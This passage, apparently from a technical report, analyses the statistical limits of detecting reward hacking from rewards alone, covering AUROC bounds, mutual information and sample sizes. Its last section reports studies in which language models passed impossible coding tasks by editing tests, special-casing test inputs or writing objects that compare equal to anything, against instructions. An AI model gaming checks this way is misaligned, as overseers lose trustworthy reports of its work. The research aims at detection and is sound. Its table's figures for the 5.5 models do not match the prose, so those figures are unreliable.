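Balanced accuracy measures a detector's performance at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes it across all thresholds. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues derived a limit on AUROC from the total variation distance (TV) between machine-written and human text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They note that the theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to rewards.

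Let $x$ be the false-alarm rate. The detection rate can't exceed $x + \mathrm{TV}$, and as a probability it can't exceed 1. The ROC curve therefore lies on or below a cap that starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The AUROC is the area under the curve, so it is at most the area under the cap. The part of the unit square above the cap is a triangle with two sides of length $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. Subtracting its area gives

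$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1 - \mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

For a TV of 0.10, this limit is 0.595. The actual AUROC in the pass-rate example is lower. An exploited attempt passes while a genuine one fails with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The two rewards are equal with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.18 + 0.74 / 2 = 0.55.

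#### Why a detector may not reach the limit

To reach an AUROC of 0.595, a detector's detection rate would have to exceed its false-alarm rate by 0.10 at every threshold below the flat part of the cap. At a false-alarm rate of zero, it would have to catch 10% of exploited attempts. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't allow this, because the honest model produces both passes and fails, so flagging either causes some false alarms. The gap is 0.10 at only one point on the ROC curve, where the detector flags every pass and no fails.

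Another pair of distributions with the same TV does reach the limit. Suppose genuine answers score low 10% of the time and middle 90% of the time, while exploited answers score middle 90% of the time and high 10% of the time. Any score other than middle then reveals which kind of answer it is. An exploited answer outscores a genuine one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and ties with it with probability 0.81, so the AUROC is 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues use the same idea to show that no tighter formula holds in general. They start from a distribution of human text and construct a machine distribution that gives some probability to texts no human would write.

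As Chakraborty and colleagues state, the likelihood-ratio test always reaches the limit on the sum of the error rates, because that takes only one good threshold. The test does not always reach the AUROC limit, as the pass-rate example shows, although they state that it does for every pair of distributions. They give 0.6 as the best possible AUROC at a TV of 0.1, but the best AUROC at that distance can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.595, depending on the shapes of the distributions.

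The lower end of that range follows from the shape of the best ROC curve. The curve never bends upwards, because a detector can choose at random between two thresholds and so reach any point on the straight line between the points they give. At one point the curve is a distance TV vertically above the diagonal. It therefore lies on or above the two straight lines that connect that point to the corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the area under those lines is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$. For a pass-or-fail reward, the two lines are the whole curve, so its AUROC is at this lower end and equals its best balanced accuracy.

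| TV | Best balanced accuracy | Lowest the best AUROC can be | Highest the best AUROC can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and a TV of 0.8 if the reward is pass-or-fail. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 1% and a detection rate of 90% needs a TV of at least 0.89.

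#### Rewards on a continuous scale

Many graders give a score on a continuous scale. Suppose that scores for genuine and exploited answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that exploited answers score half a standard deviation higher on average. The likelihood ratio rises with the score, so the best detector ranks answers by their score.

The likelihood ratio crosses 1 halfway between the two averages, a quarter of a standard deviation from each. A threshold there flags about 60% of exploited answers and 40% of genuine ones. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the TV is $2\Phi(0.25) - 1$, or about 0.20, and the best balanced accuracy is about 0.60. The AUROC is the probability that a random exploited answer scores higher than a random genuine one. The exploited score minus the genuine score is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation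 of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.64. The highest AUROC possible for any two distributions with this TV is about 0.68.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this detector catches only about 13% of exploited answers, while the cap would allow about 25%. An engineer could easily notice a difference of half a standard deviation in a plot of averages, but the difference helps little in judging a single answer.

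*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) gives lower and upper limits on the best AUROC by adding a quarter and a half of the total variation distance to 0.5. These limits are correct if the distance omits the factor of one half and so runs from 0 to 2, as in some definitions. The example's distance of 0.20 includes that factor, so using it in the formula would give an upper limit of 0.60, below the detector's actual AUROC of 0.64. With the definition used here, the limits become $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV}$. The lower one matches the geometric argument, and the upper one is slightly weaker than the limit from Sadasivan and colleagues.

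#### Limits on computing power

All of these limits apply even to a detector with unlimited computing power, so a practical detector may do worse. Sadasivan and colleagues discuss a related objection to their own theorem. A language model picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a fixed sequence from a starting number called a seed. A detector that could check every seed would recognise machine-written text almost perfectly, so in principle the TV is close to 1 and the theorem sets almost no limit. They reply that no efficient detector can check every seed, and prove that efficient detectors still face the limit that would apply if the text were truly random, apart from a negligible correction. A detector that sees a single reward avoids this difficulty because it can calculate the likelihood ratio with one division.

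### How much information a reward contains

Mutual information measures the same overlap in bits. Let $Y$ be the true label, exploited or genuine, and $R$ the reward. The mutual information $I(Y;R)$ is the average amount by which learning the reward reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;R) = \sum_{y}\sum_{r} P(y)\,P_y(r)\,\log_2\frac{P_y(r)}{P(r)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of label $y$, $P_y(r)$ is the probability of reward $r$ given that label, and $P(r)$ is the overall probability of the reward.

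In the pass-rate example, suppose the two models are equally likely to have made the attempt. Before the reward arrives, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. A pass raises the probability of exploitation from 50% to 53% and leaves 0.998 bits of uncertainty. A fail lowers the probability to 33% and leaves 0.918 bits. Since 85% of attempts pass, the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.986 bits. The reward therefore provides about 0.014 bits, or 1.4% of the information the detector needs to be certain.

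Most of the 0.014 bits come from failed answers. A detector that examines only accepted answers gets no information from the reward, because every accepted answer has a reward of 1, whatever its label.

If both labels are possible, the mutual information is zero exactly when the two reward distributions are identical. When $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the same, both equal the overall distribution $P$, so every logarithm in the formula is zero. The converse holds because the formula is a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of $P_0$ and $P_1$ from $P$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the average can be zero only if $P_0$ and $P_1$ both equal $P$.

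#### Why processing the reward adds nothing

A developer might hope to extract more from the rewards by smoothing them, normalising them or training a neural network on them. The data-processing inequality rules this out. Let $Z$ be anything that a program calculates from $R$, with or without random choices of its own. Someone who already knows $R$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $Z$, so $R$ and $Z$ together contain $I(Y;R)$ bits about the label. The pair must also contain at least as much as $Z$ alone. Therefore

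$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;R).$$

TV obeys the same rule, because a detector that has $R$ and can run the same program can test for any event defined in terms of $Z$. Tian and colleagues made this point about clipping and rescaling for identical distributions. The inequality extends it to rewards that contain some signal, which processing can preserve or weaken but can't strengthen.

Processing the scores can lose information. In the normal example, converting them to pass or fail at the halfway point discards the difference between a score just above the threshold and one far above it. The AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.60, and at even odds the mutual information falls from about 0.044 to 0.028 bits. The TV remains about 0.20 because the halfway point was already the best threshold.

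Training a model on labelled examples can still be worthwhile, because the labels help the developer estimate $P_0$ and $P_1$ and so choose a rule close to the likelihood-ratio test. A poor detector can improve this way, but only up to the limit, because after training the model's output for a new case is still a function of that case's reward alone.

Some procedures that seem only to process a reward also use new inputs. A program that subtracts the average reward for the same prompt uses the rewards of other attempts, so the limit then depends on the distributions of that whole group of rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that enough samples can overcome a small total variation distance, but this also works by adding observations.

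### What an alarm should change

An engineer who receives an alarm wants to know how probable exploitation now is. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the probability of exploitation divided by the probability of genuine work:

$$\text{odds after the reward} = \text{odds before the reward} \times L(r).$$

If exploitation accounts for 10% of attempts in the pass-rate example, the odds that an attempt is an exploit are 1 to 9 before its result is known. A pass multiplies these odds by 1.125, which gives odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. A detector that flags every pass would therefore have a precision of about 11%, meaning that share of its alarms would be right. Its user would have to review 81% of all attempts, and about eight in nine of those would be genuine.

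If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, an attempt should be flagged only when exploitation is more likely than not. With prior odds of 1 to 9, that requires a likelihood ratio above 9. Neither reward has a ratio close to that, so the detector that makes the fewest errors never flags anything. Flagging passes would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than eight times as bad as a false alarm.

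When the two distributions are identical, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every reward, so seeing the reward doesn't change the odds. A detector's precision then equals the base rate, the share of all cases that are exploited. For example, Rajan's rewarded patches had a base rate of about 6.9%, so if a reward-only detector picked 100 of them for review, they would include about seven wrong fixes on average, the same as a random sample.

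When the likelihood ratio is 1, seeing the reward doesn't change the probability of exploitation, which may already be high. If an engineer has good reason from other evidence, such as an earlier audit of the same tests, to think that 90% of rewarded answers are exploited, they should still think so after seeing the rewards.

Outside knowledge can also change the likelihood ratio itself. Suppose an engineer knows that the honest model in the leap-year example can pass at most 30% of the time, and not 60% like the exploiting one. A run with eight passes out of ten is then at least

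$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{2} \approx 84$$

times as probable under exploitation. An engineer who started at 10% should then consider exploitation at least 90% probable.

### Finding one exploited answer among ten

Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of ten accepted answers is exploited, and that each is equally likely to be the one. All ten have a reward of 1. A reward-only rule receives the same ten numbers wherever the exploited answer is, so its probability of choosing any particular answer can't depend on which one is exploited. If it chooses answer $j$ with probability $q_j$, its average chance of success is

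$$\frac{q_1 + q_2 + \cdots + q_{10}}{10} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

This puts a number on the result from Moya and colleagues that knowing exploitation has occurred doesn't identify the exploited answers.

Fano's inequality gives the general form for any number of possibilities and for rewards that contain some information. Let $J$ be the position of the exploited answer among $N$ equally likely positions, let $R$ be the full list of rewards, and let $e$ be the probability that a rule picks the wrong answer. Then

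$$h(e) + e\,\log_2(N - 1) \ge \log_2 N - I(J;R),$$

where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the rule is wrong. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the position that remains after learning the rewards. On the left, $h(e)$ covers whether the chosen answer is the right one, and $e\log_2(N-1)$ covers which of the others it is if not. With ten answers and no information, the right-hand side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. The left-hand side reaches 3.32 only at $e = 0.9$, so the inequality gives exactly the 90% error rate.

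Researchers often use versions of Fano's result that are easier to calculate but less exact. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) states one in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the possible distributions. For ten identical distributions, it guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 73%. A second lemma in the book uses total variation distances and gives the exact figure of 90%, but Chen and colleagues warn that it can be weaker than the first when the number of possibilities is very large.

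A slight difference in rewards barely helps the engineer. Suppose nine attempts come from the model that passes 80% of the time and one from the model that passes 90% of the time, and the engineer now receives all ten rewards, including any fails. The best rule for finding the one attempt from the 90% model is to pick at random among the attempts that passed, which succeeds about 11.3% of the time, compared with 10% for a blind guess. The second lemma from Chen and colleagues guarantees only that no rule succeeds more than about 28% of the time, so an engineer who relied on it would overestimate how much the rewards could help.

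## Working out whether a longer record of rewards would help

The reward from one attempt barely helps distinguish a model that passes 80% of the time from one that passes 90%. But a training run of 500 steps with 64 attempts at each step produces 32,000 rewards, and the small amount of evidence from each one accumulates.

Chakraborty and colleagues made this objection to the limit on AUROC that Sadasivan and colleagues derived for AI-written text. A detector that has to decide whether a social media account is a bot can read many of its posts. If machine and human posts differ at all, and the posts are independent, the TV between collections of $n$ posts approaches 1 as $n$ grows:

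$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0^{n}, P_1^{n}) = 1 - e^{-nC + o(n)}.$$

Here $P^n$ is the distribution of $n$ independent draws from $P$, and $C$ is the Chernoff information, a positive number that is larger when the two distributions are further apart. The $o(n)$ term becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows.

A short proof that the errors approach zero as the record grows uses $B$, the average square root of the likelihood ratio for a single reward. If rewards are independent, the likelihood ratio of a record of $n$ rewards is the product of the single-reward ratios, so its average square root is $B^n$. The best detector's two error rates add up to at most $B^n$. For pass rates of 0.8 and 0.9, $B$ is about 0.990, and $B^n$ falls below 0.10 at 228 rewards.

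If the two distributions are identical, $B = 1$ and $B^n = 1$ for every $n$, so even a million independent rewards cannot distinguish the two leap-year worlds. The KL divergence leads to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues state that the divergences of independent observations add up, so if each is zero, the total is zero for any $n$.

Chakraborty and colleagues regard exact equality between the distributions of human and model text as rare. That is reasonable, because a language model would have to match human probabilities for an enormous number of possible passages. But the distribution of a pass-or-fail reward is determined by a single number, the pass rate, and two models can easily have the same pass rate.

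In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If 0.73 had been the best possible AUROC for a single passage, a second independent passage could have raised it to only about 0.96, because the total variation distance would have been at most 0.46 for one passage and $1 - 0.54^2$, or about 0.71, for two. The single-passage classifier probably performed well below the best possible AUROC, so the experiment overstates how fast evidence accumulates.

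### How many rewards it takes

Suppose a batch of attempts comes entirely from a model with pass rate $p_0 = 0.8$ or entirely from one with pass rate $p_1 = 0.9$. The best detector counts the passes and raises an alarm above some threshold. For large batches the pass rate is roughly normally distributed, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. To have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above $p_0$ and the same number below $p_1$. That requires

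$$n \approx \left[\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1 - p_0}\right]^2 = \left[\frac{1.645\,(0.4 + 0.3)}{0.1}\right]^2 \approx 133.$$

So about 130 rewards are enough, with the threshold at a pass rate of about 86%. An engineer could collect that many in a few training steps.

Now suppose only a tenth of the attempts in a suspect batch come from the exploiting model and the rest from the honest one. The batch's pass rate is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Telling 0.80 from 0.81 with the same error rates takes about 17,000 rewards.

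| Rewards in the batch | TV for pass rates 0.80 and 0.90 | TV for pass rates 0.80 and 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | over 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | over 0.99 | 0.79 |

The TV for one reward does not determine how many rewards are needed to tell two sources apart. Pass rates of 0.45 and 0.55 also have a TV of 0.10, but telling them apart takes about 270 rewards, twice as many as for 0.8 and 0.9, because results near 50% vary more. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, a 2026 paper, therefore uses the Hellinger divergence, which is $1 - B$ here. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that when both sources are equally likely, the number of samples needed for an error probability of $\delta$ is $\log(1/\delta)/(1-B)$, up to a constant factor. For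 the two comparisons in the table, $1 - B$ is about 0.0101 and 0.00008, a ratio of 126, which is close to the ratio of 128 between the two sample sizes.

Chakraborty and colleagues give a formula in terms of TV alone, in which the number of samples grows as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so cutting the TV to a tenth multiplies the number by a hundred. They say detection requires this many samples, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. The number can also be far higher than necessary. For pass rates of 0.8 and 0.9, the inequality in the proof gives about 600 rewards, when 133 are enough. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, wrongly describes the growth as exponential in the overlap between the distributions.

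If exploited runs are rare, the engineer will want fewer false alarms. Suppose one run in a hundred is exploited. With 5% error rates, only about 16% of the flagged runs would be exploited. Raising that share to 95% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, which puts the threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the honest pass rate. The sample size rises only from 133 to roughly 330, because of the logarithm in the formula from Pensia and colleagues.

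### What these figures assume

The calculations assume that the engineer knows both pass rates exactly, which matters most when the rates are close. If the honest model's true pass rate is 0.81 rather than 0.80, the detector built for 17,000 rewards will raise a false alarm about 95% of the time. An estimate of the honest rate from 1,000 attempts would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the difference the detector is meant to find. A slightly easier mix of tasks could also shift the pass rate by a percentage point.

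They also assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each task, and all ten pass or all ten fail. Ten rewards then contain no more information than one, so the engineer needs 133 tasks and 1,330 rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, which adds terms that grow with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. Their conclusion that detection is still possible whenever the TV is above zero doesn't follow if the whole record is one strongly dependent group, because the required number of samples then grows faster than the record. If every reward is a copy of the first, the TV stays at 0.10 however long the record gets.

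Finally, every attempt in the batch has to have the same label, or at least come from the same mixture, but training runs change over time. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, describes a run by the share of attempts that hack at each step and defines onset as the first step where that share reaches half. If a model switches entirely from the honest pass rate to the exploiting one, and only the last tenth of the record comes after the switch, the average pass rate over the whole record is again 0.81. Using only recent rewards would avoid this dilution, but the time of the switch is unknown, and a short window contains fewer rewards.

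Even when all these assumptions hold, a longer record of rewards helps estimate how many attempts in the batch come from the exploiting model but doesn't help identify which ones. Suppose an engineer concludes from 17,000 rewards, or a million, that a tenth of the attempts come from that model. The probability that a particular passing attempt does is still about 11%, the same as when the detector had only that attempt's reward.

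### The order of the rewards

If each single reward has the same distribution in two runs, their records are guaranteed to have the same distribution only if the rewards are independent. For example, suppose one run alternates between pass and fail, while another alternates between ten passes and ten fails. If the detector starts watching at a random point, each reward it sees, considered alone, is a pass with probability 0.5 in both runs. The long-run average reward is also the same.

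Two consecutive rewards are enough to tell the runs apart most of the time. The two rewards always differ in the alternating run, but only one time in ten in the run with blocks. The TV is therefore 0.9 between pairs of rewards, although it is zero between single rewards. With three consecutive rewards the TV is 1, because the reward in the run with blocks can't change twice in a row.

So a detector's designer has to compare the distributions of whole reward sequences. The earlier formulas still apply if $r$ stands for an entire record, and the KL divergence still adds up if each term is conditional on the rewards that came before. In this example, the first reward contributes nothing to the divergence and the second contributes a great deal. Proving that reward-only detection is impossible in some setting requires showing that the distributions of whole sequences match. The argument by Moya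 and colleagues does this, since it covers the entire training record.

A difference in the order of rewards helps detect exploitation only if the two are related. A model that finds a hack for one type of task might pass long blocks of those tasks, but so might a model that has genuinely learned to solve them.

### Knowing where the difference lies

When a tenth of the attempts come from the exploiting model, the engineer needs 17,000 rewards because the useful ones are mixed in with all the others. If the engineer knew which tenth to examine, perhaps because only certain tasks have weak tests, 133 rewards from those tasks would be enough. Collecting them would take about 1,330 attempts in total.

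*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a similar problem in learning from human feedback. In each case, a person labels one of two answers as better. The answer that is actually better differs between two possible worlds in a share $\alpha$ of cases, called the hard cases. In hard cases, the labels are biased towards one answer by an amount $\varepsilon$. In all other cases, both labels are equally likely in either world. A learner that acts as if it were in the wrong world loses value $\gamma$.

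The bound comes from counting how much information the labels can provide. For one hard case, suppose the label favours answer A with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2 \text{ for small } \varepsilon.$$

Out of $n$ cases, about $n\alpha$ are hard, so the total divergence is at most $n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)$. A standard inequality, which Chen and colleagues also give, says that if two worlds are equally likely and have a divergence of $D$, any guess about which is real is wrong with probability at least $\tfrac14 e^{-D}$. Therefore, in at least one of the worlds,

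$$\text{expected loss} \ge \frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}.$$

For example, if 5% of cases are hard and the bias is 0.1, each case adds about 0.004 to the divergence. The learner must draw about 400 cases before the bound on the probability of a wrong guess falls to 5%.

These steps are correct, but they don't fit the paper's description of the labels. Gaikwad writes that the label favours the *truly better* answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. The better answer is A in the first world and B in the second. In the second world, a label that favours B with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ favours A with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, just as in the first. Taken literally, this description gives the labels the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of them would help. The same cancellation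 occurs in the flipped worlds of Everitt and colleagues. The formula needs labels that favour a fixed answer with different probabilities in the two worlds, as in the calculation above. In that version $\varepsilon$ measures the signal's strength, so a larger "bias" makes the learner's job easier.

In the proof, $n$ is the number of cases the learner draws, whether or not it asks for their labels. If $n$ counted only the labels, a learner that could recognise hard cases would ask for labels only on those, and the factor $\alpha$ would disappear.

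What Gaikwad calls a calibration oracle identifies hard cases, which reduces the number of labels the learner needs. With a bias of 0.1, the learner has to distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6. With 5% error rates, that takes about 65 labels, and finding 65 hard cases means drawing about 1,300 cases. Gaikwad's guarantee for the oracle is looser but has the same form, with the number of labels growing as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of cases drawn as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. The lower bound on cases drawn grows in the same way, so the oracle doesn't avoid that bound.

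A learner that can't recognise hard cases and pools all the labels needs far more of them. The fraction of pooled labels favouring answer A is 0.505 in one world and 0.495 in the other. Telling these fractions apart takes about 27,000 labels, because the number needed now grows as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)^2$. A detector that sees only rewards has the same problem, because it doesn't know which task each reward came from.

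The paper also claims that, among yes-or-no flags of this kind, nothing weaker than a perfect oracle is enough. But its proof includes the false step that if a flagger catches a share $\tau$ of hard cases, at most a share $\tau$ of the cases it flags are hard. A flagger that catches half the hard cases and never flags an easy one is a counterexample, since all the cases it flags are hard. The paper describes simulations but reports no results from them, so the only support for the bound is mathematical.

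### When genuine improvement has no single reward curve

Even when a detector is applied in the right place, it needs a distribution of honest rewards to compare against. The analysis so far has used a single distribution, such as a steady pass rate of 0.8, but training is meant to raise the pass rate. Suppose the pass rate in a run rises from 0.8 to 0.9. About 130 later rewards are enough to detect the rise, but a model that has learned to solve more tasks would produce the same rise as one that exploits the reward.

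If a genuine run could also have moved from 0.8 to 0.9 with the same distribution over reward sequences, the total variation distance between it and the exploited run is zero at every length, so a longer record can't distinguish them. A longer record also makes a carelessly built detector worse. Given 133 rewards, a detector designed to tell 0.8 from 0.9 would flag 95% of models that had genuinely improved to 0.9, and given 1,000 it would flag practically all of them.

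Statisticians call this a test between composite hypotheses, because each side is a set of possible distributions. *Finite Sample Bounds for Composite Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that there is then no single likelihood ratio to calculate. The detector has to keep its false-alarm rate low for every genuine explanation and its miss rate low for every exploited one. Let $G$ be the set of genuine explanations and $E$ the set of exploited ones. A classical theorem, which Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, trace to Lucien Le Cam and Charles Kraft, gives the best achievable result:

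$$\min_{\text{detectors}}\left(\text{worst false-alarm rate} + \text{worst miss rate}\right) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}\big(\mathrm{co}(G), \mathrm{co}(E)\big).$$

The convex hull $\mathrm{co}(G)$ contains every distribution in $G$ and every random mixture of them. The TV distance between two sets is the smallest TV distance between a member of one and a member of the other. The hull includes mixtures because a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% under each genuine explanation also has a rate of at most 5% under any mixture of them. Larsson and colleagues extend the theorem to more general sets, but the classical version covers any finite record of pass-or-fail rewards.

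A longer record can help when the exploited distribution matches a mixture of genuine distributions but no single one of them. Suppose genuine runs pass at a rate of either 0.7 or 0.95, and exploited runs pass at 0.8. If 60% of genuine runs pass at 0.7 and 40% at 0.95, their overall pass rate is also 0.8, so no detector can do better than chance with one reward. Over many rewards, though, each genuine run's pass rate stays near 0.7 or 0.95. About 200 rewards are enough to tell exploited runs from both kinds of genuine run with error rates of around 5%. A longer record wouldn't help if genuine runs could also pass at 0.8.

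A detector can sometimes work without the exact distributions. Larsson and colleagues consider scores between 0 and 1 whose average is at most $m_1$ under every genuine explanation and at least some larger value $m_2$ under every exploited one. The best detector for one score raises an alarm with probability equal to the score. Its worst false-alarm rate is $m_1$ and its worst miss rate is $1 - m_2$. With limits of 0.8 and 0.9, these rates add up to 0.9, the same as for two known pass rates. The hardest pair of distributions to tell apart, which statisticians call the least favourable distributions, consists of pass-or-fail rewards with exactly those averages. For a batch of independent scores, a detector can turn each score into a pass with probability equal to the score, and about 130 scores are again enough. All of this depends on having good reason to believe that no genuine run averages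 more than 0.8.

Experiments suggest that exploited runs vary widely as well. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from a judge with a known bias, which they created by adding 0.5 to the clean score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and bias, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and never did in the other two. The rewards also grew at different rates after onset. *SimHack* found that the same starting model can begin hacking at very different times under different training settings, and that a higher initial rate of hacking doesn't necessarily mean an earlier onset.

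With the bonus, genuine improvement and exploitation can also easily produce the same reward curve. If the average reward rises by 0.05, the clean score may have risen by 0.05, or an extra 10% of answers may have gained the bonus. Wang and colleagues could tell when the exploitation began because they recorded the clean score separately and checked which high-scoring answers had the feature, but an ordinary reward log contains neither piece of information.

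Knowing more about genuine and exploited runs can help the engineer more than a longer record. Suppose the pass rate is near 0.8 for genuine runs and near 0.9 for exploited ones, but each figure could be off by up to 0.04. In the worst case the rates are 0.84 and 0.86, and telling them apart takes about 3,400 rewards, compared with 133 for 0.8 and 0.9. If each figure could be off by 0.05, both rates could be 0.85, and then no number of rewards would be enough to tell them apart.

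## Finding out whether exploited and genuine success are rewarded alike

Reward-only detectors are most limited when exploited and genuine work earn nearly the same rewards. Whether they do depends on the grader, the tasks and the model, so an engineer has to check this for each system.

### Why the rewards often match

A pass-or-fail verifier gives every accepted answer the same reward. For example, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). In one stage of training, a program earned a reward of 1 if it ran and gave the right outputs on 1,000 random inputs, and 0 otherwise. A program that fooled those checks would have earned the same 1 as a sound one. The TV distance between the rewards of accepted exploited answers and those of accepted genuine ones is therefore zero, whatever the pass rates are.

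Scores on a finer scale can match too if most answers reach the maximum. If 90% of genuine answers and 90% of exploited ones get full marks, the TV distance between the two score distributions is at most 0.10, however much the remaining scores differ.

Selecting only high-scoring answers removes much of any remaining difference between exploited and genuine scores. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, exploited answers score half a standard deviation higher on average, and the TV is about 0.20. About 2.3% of genuine answers and 6.7% of exploited ones score more than two standard deviations above the genuine average. If an engineer looks only at those answers, the TV is only about 0.07, because most of the information in the scores was in whether an answer passed the cutoff. If 10% of all answers are exploited, about 25% of the selected ones are, but their exact scores do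 little to show which ones. The earlier comparison of answers with rewards above 0.85 showed the same effect.

### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

The two reward distributions differ when exploitation earns a reward that genuine work can't. If a share $p$ of exploited cases earn such a reward, a detector that flags only those rewards catches that share with no false alarms, so the TV is at least $p$.

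*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation deliberately by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test, which in the leap-year task would mean requiring the function to classify 2023 as a leap year. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. A program that follows the description fails either version, so every pass is counted as cheating.

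Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports, Zhong and colleagues ran these tests on the original human fix and on the unchanged code, which should both fail. They discarded the alterations for which either passed (8.8% of the one-off ones and 3.4% of the conflicting ones), leaving 349 tasks in each version. They also altered 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, but had no standard solutions to check those alterations against.

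Eight models attempted the tasks. They could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description. OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the expected value, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. For one conflicting task, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any piece of text.

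Later models still do this, at very different rates. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All of these passes were on one-off tasks, and each time the model had written a special case to satisfy the altered test. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, went from cheating on 3% of the LiveCodeBench tasks to 38% after training in coding environments that reward hacking.

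| Model | Impossible tasks | Share passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench, altered | 81% | Biyani and Dvijotham |
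| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 43% | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 5.6% | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 3.3% | Ghosh |

The prompts, tools and numbers of attempts differ between these studies, so the table isn't a ranking of models.

A pass is stronger evidence of cheating when the description clearly rules out an honest pass. Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of their 349 altered tests check behaviour that the description never specifies. If the same share of the ImpossibleBench tasks had this flaw, and GPT-5 had passed all the flawed ones without cheating, it would still have cheated on about 61% of the one-off tasks. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents and the pass rate fell almost to zero, which also suggests that accidental passes are rare.

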